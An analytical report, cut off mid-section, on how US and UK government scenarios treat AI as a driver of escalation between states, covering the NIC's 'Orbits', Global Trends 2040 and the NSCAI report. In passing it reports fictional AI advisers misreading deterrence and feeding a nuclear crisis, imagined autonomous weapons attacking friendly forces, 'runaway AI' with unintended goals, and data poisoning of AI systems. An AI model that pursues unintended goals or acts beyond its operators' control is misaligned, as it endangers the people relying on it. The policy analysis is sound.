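# Government scenarios of AI-driven conflict between states

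## What official scenarios are and what escalation means

Governments publish scenarios, written accounts of how the future might go, so that officials can test their plans against them. Since 2017 some of these have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of conflict between states, making a crisis worse, contributing to an arms race or raising the chance of war between great powers. The main examples come from two US bodies, the National Intelligence Council and the National Security Commission on AI, and two British ones, the Government Office for Science and the Ministry of Defence.

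Officials write a scenario to test whether their plans would survive an imagined war, but a reader who mistakes it for a prediction will believe that the government expects that war. The terms for escalation are also easy to misread, because specialists give "inadvertent" and "accidental" different meanings, though most people use them interchangeably.

### Scenarios, forecasts, estimates and wargames

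A scenario is a coherent story about one possible future, usually written as part of a set. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British officials, describes a standard method. Workshop participants list the forces changing their field, then sort them by importance and predictability. A force that is very important and hard to predict is called a critical uncertainty. The group picks two of these as axes, which gives four quadrants, and writes a story for each. Officials can then stress-test a policy by asking how it would fare in each of the four futures.

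A forecast is a statement of what will probably happen, with a date, a probability or both. Many forecasts come from models that extend past trends. The Government Office for Science warns that such models rely on the whole system continuing to work as it does now, so they become less reliable the further ahead they look. Forecasts have an advantage over scenarios because anyone can later score a forecaster's record, provided the forecaster put numbers on enough questions.

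An intelligence estimate is a judgement by intelligence agencies on a particular question, often what another government can do or means to do. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires US intelligence analysts who express a likelihood to use a fixed set of terms, from "almost no chance" through "roughly even chance" to "almost certain". The concern with precise wording predates the directive. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who founded the US Office of National Estimates, recalled an early Cold War estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. The answer might have been unknowable, since Soviet leaders might not yet have decided, but Kent held that the analysts still had to judge how likely an attack was and find words that conveyed exactly that.

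Threat assessments cover more topics than scenarios do, over a shorter period. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) summarises the US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 as dealing with the most critical threats of the coming year. AI is among the technologies it covers. The assessment also has a different standing from a scenario. When Gabbard presented it to the Senate as Director of National Intelligence, she described the briefing as a statutory duty and its content as the intelligence community's assessment (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

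A wargame often takes its opening situation from a scenario, but people then play the two sides and make the decisions, so the organisers do not know the ending in advance. Runaway escalation can therefore surprise them in a way that it cannot surprise someone writing a scenario. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and four colleagues, is a report from RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces. It describes a wargame sponsored by the US Air Force in 2004 in which the conflict escalated out of control and surprised both the players and the controllers. This was one of several such episodes in major US wargames over a few years.

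### Why scenarios usually carry no probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) excludes estimates of likelihood. The Office bases its main argument on a distinction between risk and deep uncertainty. With risk, the possible outcomes are known, and more data can improve estimates of their probability. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of outcomes is unknown, and the Office holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this.

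There are also technical reasons not to assign the scenarios probabilities, and they are at least as strong. Probabilities need outcomes that exclude one another, and the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all its scenarios. Likelihood also played little part in how the scenarios were selected. For the first edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), officials combined the extremes of five uncertainties into 32 possible worlds and removed the incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

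Both editions are also "policy-off", meaning that their scenarios assume the British government takes no new action, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The first edition contains no largely benign future, because most of the experts consulted thought governments would have to act to contain the risks and secure the benefits. The Government Office for Science also concedes in that edition that it is implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. A probability assigned to one of these scenarios would therefore describe a world that the office does not expect.

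These are good reasons for not assigning probabilities to whole scenarios, but weaker reasons for leaving out probabilities altogether. Whether two named states will be at war by 2030 is, like Kent's question about Yugoslavia, narrow enough to have an answer. An analyst could estimate the probability of that war without estimating the probability of a whole scenario. When officials choose not to give such estimates, a planner with five alarming scenarios has little help in deciding which to spend money on.

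The British Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environments 2040* (2026) takes a middle course, sorting its conclusions into three kinds of "bet". Good bets are features that appear in all of the futures the staff examined, and probable bets appear in many. The third kind covers events that the staff think unlikely but whose consequences would be profound. This is useful for someone designing an army, but the first two grades mostly reflect how many of the five imagined futures share a feature, so a mistaken assumption common to all five would be classed as a good bet.

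Official documents also mix scenarios with forecasts. In the findings that accompany its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science states that AI capabilities will keep increasing and that it expects global competition to continue. Unlike the scenarios a few pages later, these statements predict what will happen, so events can prove them wrong.

### The bodies and their documents

The National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends*, a report on the world two decades ahead, every four years from 1997 to 2021. The Council wrote it for policymakers drawing up a national security strategy early in each presidential term, and also released it to the public. In the final edition, from 2021, the Council first projects trends in population, environment, economics and technology, where it claims reasonable confidence, and then presents scenarios.

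Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation act for 2019. Its 15 commissioners, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, had to recommend to the President and Congress how the United States should develop AI for national security. NSCAI's *Final Report* is a strategy "for winning the AI era" and includes draft laws and executive orders. It belongs among the scenarios because its advice depends on an account of how AI could lead to conflict, but that account is also part of the commissioners' argument for the course of action they recommend.

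The Government Office for Science supports the UK government's chief scientific adviser and runs long-range studies for other departments. It first worked on AI futures between April and September 2023, for a paper called *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. The 2025 edition of the Office's scenarios is mainly for government departments and outside experts who work on AI policy, while the 2026 edition is designed for use across government, in every policy area. Both editions look less far ahead than is usual in the field. The Office's manual recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty, but the 2026 edition looks less than five years ahead.

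Armed forces need to plan further ahead, because a ship or aircraft ordered today may serve for decades. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* looks furthest ahead, to 2055, and is meant to keep planners from assuming a future that fits their preconceptions. In *Future Operating Environments 2040*, the futures staff worked out what British forces might face by 2040 in that study's five possible worlds. Its main users are the people who design forces and choose equipment.

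| Document | Body | Published | Looks ahead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends*, sixth edition | National Intelligence Council | 2017 | about 2035 |
| *Global Trends*, seventh edition | National Intelligence Council | March 2021 | 2040 |
| *Final Report* | NSCAI | March 2021 | no single date |
| *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | Government Office for Science | October 2023 | 2030 |
| *Global Strategic Trends*, seventh edition | Ministry of Defence | 2024 | 2055 |
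| *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* | Government Office for Science | April 2025 (written in 2023) | 2030 |
| *Future Operating Environments 2040* | Ministry of Defence | March 2026 | 2040 |
| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030 |

Calling these publications "official" is slightly misleading. Government staff wrote them and governments published them, but publication does not commit a government to the views in them. The Council described *Global Trends* as its own perspective, not as the coordinated view of the US intelligence agencies or as US policy. The 2026 AI scenarios and *Future Operating Environments 2040* carry similar disclaimers.

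### Escalation and its three forms

After the runaway wargame of 2004, the Air Force asked RAND for a study of escalation, published as *Dangerous Thresholds*. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. RAND researchers still use this definition. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army, starts from it.

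Escalation depends on what each side considers important, so more violence is not always escalation. A small act can be a large escalation if it crosses a line that the other side cares about. The line may concern the kind of weapon, the type of target, where the war is fought or the aims of the fighting. The two sides may disagree about where the line is, and one of them may not know that it exists.

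Deliberate escalation happens when a state crosses a line more or less knowingly because it hopes to gain from doing so. In the First World War, Germany tried to cripple Britain's war economy through unrestricted submarine warfare, attacking shipping without the customary limits. But Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the state that commits it does not expect the other side to see it as crossing a line. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove the North Korean army out of the South and advanced towards the Chinese border. Officials in Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China's leaders had tried to signal that they would fight, but did so too subtly, and they sent in their army. Historians long thought that the advance towards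 the border river had provoked China. Later research in Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, far to the south, so the UN forces may have crossed it well before anyone thought the danger was acute.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody in command ordered. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities. RAND also includes deliberate acts by soldiers who defy or misunderstand their leaders' wishes. By that definition, a weapon that works as its engineers intended can still cause accidental escalation if it attacks something its commanders did not want attacked.

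The division is useful because each form calls for a different remedy. Governments try to deter deliberate escalation by threatening punishment or ensuring that the move would fail. Deterrence does nothing against inadvertent escalation, because the other side does not know it is escalating. Governments address that risk by learning the opponent's thresholds and stating their own. To prevent accidents, commanders rely on training, reliable equipment and clear rules about when troops may fire. These remedies can conflict. For example, keeping forces on high alert may deter an attack but make an accident more likely.

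Real cases often combine these forms of escalation. A government that strikes back after a false report of an attack acts deliberately, but the cause looks more like an accident. The accidental raid on London was followed by deliberate decisions to bomb Berlin and launch the Blitz.

That last point partly answers the sceptical argument in the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is hard to dispute as a claim about how wars begin, but Korea and the Blitz were escalations of wars already under way, and in both cases leaders authorised the response. History gives more reason to doubt scenarios in which a malfunction alone starts a war than scenarios in which a malfunction or a misread move leads frightened leaders to choose war.

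### Reasons to strike first

A crisis is stable when neither side would gain by striking first. Stability depends heavily on whether each side's forces could survive an attack and still hit back. The political scientist Barry Posen showed in the 1980s how a conventional war in Europe might have undermined that stability. NATO would probably have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and missile submarines as part of ordinary operations. Moscow could have believed that NATO was removing its early warning and the weapons it needed to retaliate. Soviet leaders might then have used nuclear weapons because they feared they would soon be unable to. RAND sees similar "use-or-lose" pressure on new nuclear powers, whose small arsenals may not survive a first strike.

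Pre-emption is a strike made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, as Arab armies gathered on its borders, though historians disagree about whether an Egyptian attack was imminent. In a preventive war, the attacker believes it will be weaker later and prefers to fight now, even though it does not expect to be attacked soon. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was a single raid with the same motive. According to Mazarr and colleagues, its purposes were to impede Iraq's efforts to build nuclear weapons and to signal that Israel would obstruct them.

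A state that fears an imminent attack may hold back if it receives convincing evidence that none is coming. The same evidence does little to reassure a state that fears how strong its rival will be in ten years, because a rival that is peaceful today can still become dominant.

### Five questions for every document

The documents differ in length, purpose and candour, so a comparison needs the same questions for each.

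1. What starts the conflict? It could be a decision, a misread act, a malfunction, or a shift in power that one side wants to stop before it is complete.

2. Who or what acts? In 2008 RAND could treat it as almost axiomatic that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". Some scenarios keep to that, with AI as an adviser or a tool, and others have the AI system do something that nobody ordered.

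3. How fast does it move? Technology that lets forces fight faster also lets them cross thresholds faster. A crisis that unfolds over months leaves time for diplomacy, and one that unfolds in minutes may leave no time even for a telephone call.

4. Where does it stop? "Tensions rise" and "nuclear weapons are used" are very different endings, and a vague text can suggest the graver one without committing to it. Mazarr and colleagues point out that once a war has broken through a limit, the limit is hard to restore without ending the war, so a scenario in which the fighting halts partway owes the reader a reason.

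5. How likely do the authors say it is? The answer may be a number, a word such as "likely", a grade such as "probable bet", or nothing at all. It also matters whether the statement comes from the story itself or from the findings printed around it, where the authors may be making an ordinary forecast.

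## The US National Intelligence Council: AI makes old rivalries more dangerous

The US National Intelligence Council expects the wars of the next two decades to start for familiar reasons, such as competition for resources, ideological differences and the pursuit of power. In its view, AI changes how states fight and how easily a conflict spreads. The Council set out this view mainly in a fictional nuclear crisis from 2017, the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*, and a companion paper on how armed forces will fight in 2040.

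### "Orbits": a nuclear crisis in 2028

The fictional crisis comes from "Orbits", one of three scenarios in the edition of *Global Trends* that the National Intelligence Council published in January 2017. The scenario is written as a memoir by the national security adviser to a fictional President Smith. In 2032, near the end of Smith's second term, the adviser looks back on years in which the great powers came close to war.

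The story starts in the early 2020s, when political polarisation and a tight budget limit what the United States does abroad. China, Russia and Iran each try to dominate their own regions, avoiding open war and relying on propaganda, cyber intrusions, economic pressure and proxy forces. Smith pushes back by strengthening US alliances and sending American forces more often to assert rights such as freedom of navigation. Meanwhile, China, Russia and Iran deploy more long-range precision weapons. The adviser admits that Washington did not grasp how insecure these three governments felt at home, and so how little room they thought they had to compromise. American policy is therefore part of the story, whereas the British AI scenarios leave out new government action.

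Three incidents almost lead to wider conflict. A Chinese underwater autonomous vehicle collides with a Japanese Coast Guard ship near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Cyberattacks hit European financial centres, and investigators blame Russian hackers. Iran threatens to fire missiles at Saudi energy and desalination plants. The Council describes the collision in only part of one sentence, although it is the only point in the story where an uncrewed machine could have set off a confrontation between major powers by itself.

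The main crisis begins when India and Pakistan both abandon the Second Indus Waters Treaty, an imagined successor to the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between them. Both withdrawals are deliberate political steps, and no shots have yet been fired. Soon afterwards, a series of explosions hits New Delhi. The Indian government quickly blames extremist groups based in Pakistan, and Islamabad denies involvement. The adviser never reveals whether that denial is true. The escalation is deliberate if Pakistani officials ordered the bombings, but closer to accidental if neither government did, even though India holds Pakistan responsible.

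Both countries then deliberately mobilise their forces, perhaps as a precaution or a warning. Inadvertent escalation becomes possible because a mobilisation that one side intends as a deterrent can look to the other like preparation for an attack. A few days of cyberattacks follow, which keep both sides from understanding what is happening. The attacker, whom the Council does not identify, acts deliberately but may not have considered that a nuclear power is more dangerous when it cannot see what is happening. NATO might have frightened Moscow in a similar way by destroying Soviet radars.

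According to a later investigation, AI systems that supported military decision makers misinterpreted one side's attempts at deterrence as signs of aggressive intent. This is an almost pure case of inadvertent escalation, since the state that sent the signal wanted to prevent an attack. The software's error is a kind of accident, although the software fires no weapons itself and only gives bad advice that people act on.

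The result is the first use of a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945, in a South Asian desert. The Council does not say which country used it or against what. Nothing in the story suggests a malfunction or a rogue officer, so presumably a government chose to use it. If its leaders believed the warnings of aggression, they were acting pre-emptively.

The United States, with China's help, then quickly defuses the crisis, narrowly avoiding a full nuclear exchange. The American and Chinese presidents share the Nobel Peace Prize. The shock also leads to agreements with China and Russia that limit the most destabilising weapons.

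The adviser credits luck and joint mediation by Washington and Beijing with stopping the war after one explosion. The mediation is broadly believable, because neither power would gain from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. But in the same memoir the two powers are close to conflict with each other, and the adviser does not explain what they offered or threatened to make India and Pakistan stop. In its commentary after the story, the Council concedes that a near disaster might not bring rivals together in this way.

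### The crisis without AI

Most of this crisis would still happen without the AI systems. The treaty would collapse, explosions would hit New Delhi, and both armies would mobilise while cyberattacks kept information from their leaders. The Council had worried about a similar sequence of events before it included AI in one. Its *Global Trends 2030*, published in December 2012, expressed concern about what would follow another major terrorist attack on India from territory under Pakistan's control, and warned that a future war between the two countries could go nuclear.

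The 2017 edition also contains a factual assessment, not involving AI, of the nuclear danger in South Asia. The Council expected Pakistan to pursue short-range "battlefield" nuclear weapons for use against an opposing army, and to consider basing others at sea. India and Pakistan had until then stored their warheads apart from their missiles, which gives leaders time to reconsider. A submarine on patrol has to carry the two together, so this safeguard would disappear. The Council also noted that the countries had no settled doctrine for incidents between nuclear-armed vessels.

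In "Orbits", AI contributes a misreading at the moment when a correct reading might have kept the war conventional. Human officers could have made the same mistake without it. American officials misjudged China's signals over Korea in 1950 with no software to mislead them, and the officers in "Orbits" are also hampered by days of cyberattacks. At most, the story supports the conclusion that AI made nuclear use more likely. The adviser says only that the systems "made the crisis worse".

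The Council does not say whether both sides relied on such systems, whether the cyberattacks had fed them false data, or whether any officer questioned their advice, so readers cannot judge how much worse the systems made the crisis. The remedy also depends on these details. If an attacker had corrupted the data, a more capable model might have made the same error, and the armed forces would have needed better cyber defences. If the data were sound and the model misclassified deterrence as aggression, the armed forces would have needed to test it before relying on it. The Council imagined its scenario in 2017, before researchers ran experiments on how AI models behave in simulated crises.

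In its commentary on "Orbits", the Council warns that four kinds of new capability could cause conflicts to escalate in ways that people do not yet understand: hypersonic weapons (missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way), autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, and cyber operations. The Council does not list AI software that advises commanders, although this software has a bigger part in the story than any of the four except cyber operations.

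The Council gave "Orbits" no probability, though elsewhere in the same edition it forecast that the risk of war between states would increase over the next two decades. Gregory Treverton, who had chaired the Council until January 2017, discussed the scenario that April in an opinion article, *If Today's Geopolitical Trends Continue* (Treverton, 2017). He repeated that the scenarios were not predictions, but wrote that "Orbits" described the track the world seemed to be on, with nationalism and domestic insecurity rising. A line above the article, which appeared three months after the scenario was published, presented it as a forecast with a date: in 11 years someone would use a nuclear weapon, and China and America would defuse the crisis.

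### How the Council writes *Global Trends*

The Strategic Futures Group, a team within the Council, led the work on the 2017 and 2021 editions. The US government has since abolished the group. For the 2017 edition, the Council's staff spent two years on research, visited more than 35 countries and met more than 2,500 people. They began by reviewing the assumptions behind US planning since 1945 to find those most at odds with how the world was changing. They also ran simulations, similar to wargames, in which teams of experts represented the main states.

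The scenarios came out of three uncertainties: how governments and citizens would settle what they expect of each other, how the major powers would compete and cooperate, and how far states would prepare early for slow-moving problems such as climate change and new technology. Each scenario follows a different response to near-term turbulence. In "Islands", countries turn inward, partly because AI and automation have displaced more workers than economists expected and the backlash pushes governments out of trade agreements. In "Communities", cities, companies and charities take over much of what national governments used to do. In "Orbits", the world is divided into regional spheres of influence.

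The Council describes good scenarios as "far more art than science". This research can make it plausible that AI advisers would misread a deterrent signal in 2028, but it cannot establish that they would. A writer chose to have AI advisers make that mistake and could have had a tired intelligence officer make it instead.

The next edition drew on similar work. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thank the State Department's intelligence bureau for hosting dozens of workshops with outside experts, and several contractors for organizing simulations and scenario exercises.

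The Council added AI to an argument it was already making about war, and gave it more space with each edition. In its 2012 chapters on conflict and new technology, the Council mentioned AI once, as something that might one day help organisations find useful information in very large collections of data. It also discussed military robots and drones in these chapters, without suggesting that either would make states more likely to go to war. It already believed that the chance of interstate war was rising, because of the changing ambitions of major powers, disputes over resources and the spread of precise and accessible weapons. By 2017 it was warning that AI without regulatory standards was "likely to be inherently dangerous to humans", and by 2021 AI had its own section.

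### Five futures for 2040

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) ends with five scenarios. Their introduction, *Scenarios for 2040*, lists the three questions behind them: how severe global challenges will become, how states and other organisations will engage with the world, and what states will prioritise. In three of the scenarios, problems worsen gradually and the rivalry between the United States and China shapes most of what happens. In the other two, a severe shock makes that rivalry less important.

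| Scenario | The United States and China | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | The United States and its allies pull ahead. China makes threatening moves in the South China Sea but avoids the costs of direct violence. | A source of growth, and a technology in which the democracies lead |
| A World Adrift | China coerces Taiwan into talks on unification, and no other state is in a position to resist its rise in Asia. The risk of armed conflict between China and other regional powers grows. | Not mentioned |
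| Competitive Coexistence | The two restore trade, and the risk of major war is low. Each camp intervenes to keep small conflicts from growing. | Not mentioned |
| Separate Silos | The world splits into blocs that fight smaller wars over resources. The largest militaries avoid fighting one another directly, and nuclear weapons spread. | Helps some blocs to manage with less outside trade |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | After a global famine, China and the European Union lead a campaign against climate change and poverty, which the United States slowly joins. | Not mentioned |

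None of the five scenarios includes a war between the United States and China, and AI doesn't cause or worsen a conflict in any of them. Where AI appears, it is an economic asset. Of the eight scenarios in the 2017 and 2021 editions, "Orbits" is the only one in which AI makes a war worse.

The three questions partly explain this. They concern global problems, engagement and priorities, so the scenarios differ mainly in how well the world cooperates. None of them is about whether the great powers fight. The choice is defensible in a report that also has to cover migration, ageing and the climate. But a planner who used only the scenarios would never have to test a plan against the kind of war the Council describes earlier in the report.

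### Why the Council expects a higher risk of war

That description is in *International*, the chapter on relations between states in the National Intelligence Council's report. The Council expects the armed forces of the major powers to try to avoid full-scale war because it would take too many lives and resources. But it judges that the risk of such a war is likely to increase, either through miscalculation or because governments refuse to compromise on core issues. It cites new technology and the wider range of targets that comes with it, a growing number of armed groups, weaker deterrence, and the decay of treaties and norms.

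AI matters most to the Council's argument about speed. Cheap sensors will collect far more information than a military staff can digest, so many armed forces will need AI to make sense of it and to prepare options for leaders. Conflicts will also escalate faster and with less warning, which will put commanders under pressure to delegate or even automate some decisions. The Council expects this added speed to increase the risk of miscalculation and of inadvertent escalation to full-scale war, the same danger that the story "Orbits" describes. A leader with only ten minutes to decide has no time to ask an opponent what a troop movement meant, and has to rely on whatever the staff or the software reports.

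New technology also gives attackers more to aim at, including power grids, financial systems, computer networks and satellites. Some attacks on these targets would cut communications or weaken the systems that warn of an attack. Others would let a state hurt a rival without conventional force. Many governments may prefer this approach because it costs less and does not amount to declaring war. The Council thinks this will blur the boundary between competition and conflict, and that states will then want superiority at every level of violence.

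The Council also expects more groups, including hackers and terrorist organisations, to join some future conflicts between states. Governments already use proxies and private military companies to reduce their own risks and costs, as Russia and Turkey have done in Libya and Syria. This trend has little to do with AI, but it makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack, which was the problem after the explosions in "Orbits".

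Deterrence requires an opponent to know which acts will bring retaliation. Many countries have no clear doctrine for their new weapons, and the Council expects this to make shared understandings harder to reach. The same uncertainty about thresholds produces inadvertent escalation. The Council adds that leaders in a crisis might strike first to avoid losing their advanced weapons in a surprise attack. It also considers nuclear use more likely than before, partly because states are building accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons for the battlefield and may come to see a "limited" nuclear strike as an option.

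The last reason is that governments may struggle to agree on arms control for AI. They define AI differently, the same systems have civilian uses, and private companies, often international ones, develop them. The Council thinks the incentive to agree could grow if crises show how dangerous unrestrained weapons development is. In "Orbits", the agreements also come after a disaster. Neither account explains how governments might reach agreements without one.

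In its chapter on technology, the Council adds that widespread use of AI in warfare increases the risk of "unintended engagement or escalation". It also expects armed forces to develop ways of confusing an opponent's AI. That would make a misreading like the one in "Orbits" more likely, because a state could cause errors without being able to choose which ones. For example, a system that can no longer tell a tank from a truck may also mistake an exercise for an invasion.

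These forecasts are hard to score because the Council states the direction of the change and calls it likely without giving a starting level or a size. The statement would be true whether the annual chance of a great-power war rose from one in a thousand to two in a thousand or from one in a hundred to one in ten, but a government would prepare very differently for the two.

### Hypersonic missiles, grey zones and failing robots

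The companion paper, the National Intelligence Council's *The Future of the Battlefield*, is about the weapons themselves. It applies to hypersonic missiles the old, familiar argument that some weapons give an advantage to whoever uses them first. An attacker with enough of these missiles could hit an opponent's military sites and civilian infrastructure almost simultaneously, before the defenders could respond. Because the missiles fly so far, the attacker would not need to move many forces into position beforehand, so the victim would have fewer warning signs.

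These advantages also make the missiles worth destroying early. If tension is high and both sides have them, leaders may fear losing their missiles to a first strike and feel pressure to use them first. This extends the use-or-lose problem of small nuclear arsenals to conventional weapons. The Council had already warned in 2017 that a crisis between two militaries with long-range precision weapons could escalate quickly, because both would have an incentive to strike before they were attacked.

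The Council makes this conditional on hypersonic weapons proving as effective and as hard to stop as people commonly assume. It also describes technologies and tactics that could weaken the incentive to strike first. Lasers and high-power microwaves might shoot the missiles down, although lasers need a clear line of sight and attackers could harden missiles against microwaves. Armed forces can also spread out so that no single attack disables them, provided their communications survive.

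AI has only a supporting part in this argument, since the speed and range come from the missile. AI helps the attacker locate launchers, which it must do before it can destroy them. The Council thinks that finders may have the advantage over hiders by 2040, and that cheaper sensors and more computing power could make even submarines easier to detect. It also reports that China is putting nuclear weapons to sea so that it can still retaliate after an attack. The Council does not connect these two points, but together they are more worrying than its argument about hypersonic missiles. If one side could track the other's missile submarines, it would threaten the forces that make a nuclear first strike pointless.

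The paper's argument about the "grey zone", meaning hostile acts short of open war, does not depend on any weapon working as advertised. States use deniable forces, cyberattacks and disinformation to gain something without a war. But neither side can be sure how the other will react when state-backed contractors die in battle, or when a cyberattack disables infrastructure or disrupts an election. In the Council's view, a state that uses these methods assumes that its opponent will not escalate, and if it is wrong, the result is inadvertent escalation. This could happen with the technology of 2021 or even 1950. AI would mainly make such acts cheaper and more frequent.

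The paper also covers weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The Council thinks that some countries may not require such approval and that fully autonomous lethal weapons could be in use by 2040. Today's AI does well at narrow tasks but makes mistakes when its inputs are confusing or unexpected, as they often are in combat. The Council imagines weapons overwhelmed by such inputs shutting down, wandering off or attacking friendly forces.

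All three of these failures hurt the army that owns the weapons. The Council presents them as obstacles to using AI effectively in battle, not as a way for war to spread. A weapon that attacks its own side gives the enemy no reason to escalate. An attack on a neutral ship, a city or a nuclear base that commanders had meant to spare would be more dangerous, and RAND would class it as accidental escalation. The Council does not discuss such an attack here, although its story of the collision near the Senkaku Islands comes close to describing one.

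The Council expects future wars between major powers to be extremely violent from the outset and perhaps also long and inconclusive. It compares the opening attack to Pearl Harbor, where Japan crippled the US Pacific battleship fleet in 1941 and killed more than 2,400 Americans. A future attacker could inflict similar losses within minutes. The victim might give up in shock or, as the United States did, fight on whatever the losses. The Council observes that for centuries states have started wars believing that some advantage would bring a quick victory, and that they were often wrong.

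AI could lead to war even if it works badly, as long as leaders believe it will give them an easy win. The Council had similarly warned in 2012 that accurate weapons could make attackers overconfident. In 2017 it named overconfidence about controlling escalation as a reason to expect more conflict. Of the Council's arguments about technology, this one perhaps has the most historical support.

### What the Council leaves out

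The battlefield paper opens with the Council's central claim, that wars will keep their old causes. But according to its scope note, the paper does not examine the causes of future conflicts in detail, so the claim is an assumption, not a finding. The history of war makes it a reasonable assumption, but the Council did not test it against the possibility that AI might give states a new reason to fight.

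The assumption that wars will keep their old causes would also be hard to disprove. The Council's list of causes includes the pursuit of power and influence, which would cover a war over AI as easily as a war over a province. An assumption this broad is little help in predicting whether AI will make wars more frequent.

In its passages on AI and on the risk of war, the Council leaves out the obvious possibility of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival for fear of being overtaken in the next few years. The leaders it describes strike first because they fear losing their weapons in the next few hours. Yet the Council expects the first states to master AI to gain an advantage over others, and it mentions the possibility of new technological hegemonies in the 2030s. In the battlefield paper it reports Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading nation in AI would "become ruler of the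 world". A state that believed this and saw a rival about to take the lead would have a motive to attack before it was too late.

The Council treats misaligned AI, which pursues goals its operators did not intend, in a similar way. In the technology chapter, it lists "runaway AI" with nuclear war and engineered pandemics among threats that could damage life on a global scale. It calls such events unlikely and hard to forecast. It does not ask whether states might respond to the danger of runaway AI by threatening one another, or whether an arms race might increase that danger.

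One could object that all this comes from treating AI as one technology among many, when it may matter more than the rest. The 2021 edition certainly gives AI little emphasis. World Politics Review's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*, a review published after the edition's release on 8 April, names technology as one of four main trends, alongside population, economics and climate. The technology chapter covers AI alongside new materials, biotechnology, space and the spread of connected devices.

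The Council has a serious case for the broad view, partly because technologies do their damage in combination. A hypersonic missile needs sensors to find its target, software to interpret their data and a network to carry the order, so an analyst who studied AI alone would miss the pressure to strike first. The Council also doubts that anyone can pick the decisive technology in advance. In the battlefield paper it points out that some celebrated weapons had little effect, while others, such as gunpowder, changed war profoundly. In 2017 it cited nuclear fusion at low temperatures as a breakthrough that experts had promised but that never arrived. The broad view also suits the purpose of *Global Trends*, which is to help a new administration write a strategy for everything. In his introduction to the 2017 edition, Treverton warned that people easily confuse recent, dramatic events with more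 important ones.

This is a good defence against the charge that the Council neglected AI as a component of weapons. In "Orbits" the AI is dangerous only because two nuclear powers are already mobilising against each other without reliable information, and a narrower study might have missed that. But states could also fight over AI itself, and AI could speed up progress in all the other technologies on the list. The defence is weaker here, because a catalogue with one entry for each technology has no place for either possibility.

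The Council's historical example gives a reason to doubt that future weapons are easier to predict than how they will be used. The Council argues that an observer in 1919 could easily have predicted that the next great war would involve aircraft, aircraft carriers, tanks and submarines, because all of them already existed, and that the hard part was predicting how armies and navies would use them. That is true of these four weapons, but the observer's list would have left out the atomic bomb, which did not exist in 1919 and changed relations between the great powers more than any of the four.

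## The National Security Commission on AI: win the race and avoid accidental war

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) treated AI as central to national power, while the National Intelligence Council treated it as one technology among many. The NSCAI's final report, released on 1 March 2021, is a 16-chapter strategy based on one expected future, in which China and Russia use AI against the United States and American safety depends on how fast the country adapts.

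Scenarios would have forced the commissioners to ask whether their advice would still be sound if AI worked less well than the armies buying it expected, or if China were willing to limit its weapons. The commissioners also had a stake in the subject. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and its members included senior executives of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sell computing to the government.

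### The conflict the Commission expects

In its executive summary, NSCAI warns that America's technological lead is under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It thinks China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends continue.

Most of the threats in NSCAI's opening chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, fall short of open war. Rivals already spread propaganda, steal data and break into networks without AI, and the Commission expects AI to make these attacks more precise and more numerous. A propagandist could send each of a million people a different message, fitted to that person's habits and emotional state. Rivals could also use AI to automate cyberattacks, engineer a deadlier pathogen, or search stolen and purchased records for people to coerce.

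AI systems are targets too. An attacker can greatly change how a system behaves by making small changes to its data. The Commission cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems.

The Commission expects AI to speed up the search for targets in open war. *AI and Warfare*, the third chapter, describes how information now usually passes from a sensor through a series of people to a ship, aircraft or gun that can fire. AI would automate some of these steps and later link many sensors and weapons in a web. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) predicts that decision times will shrink from minutes to seconds. Human operators could not stop a drone swarm or a missile attack at that speed without help from machines, so the commissioners call defending without AI "an invitation to disaster".

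They therefore want the Department of Defense to reach "military AI readiness" by 2025. By then its personnel should have basic digital skills and use AI throughout their training, exercises and operations. The department should define a common network for all the services by the end of 2021, and give up older equipment unsuited to this kind of war. The commissioners also tell senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies".

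### Four judgements on autonomous weapons

The Commission deals with accidental war in its fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). Before it discusses the risks, it makes four judgements in favour of building the weapons:

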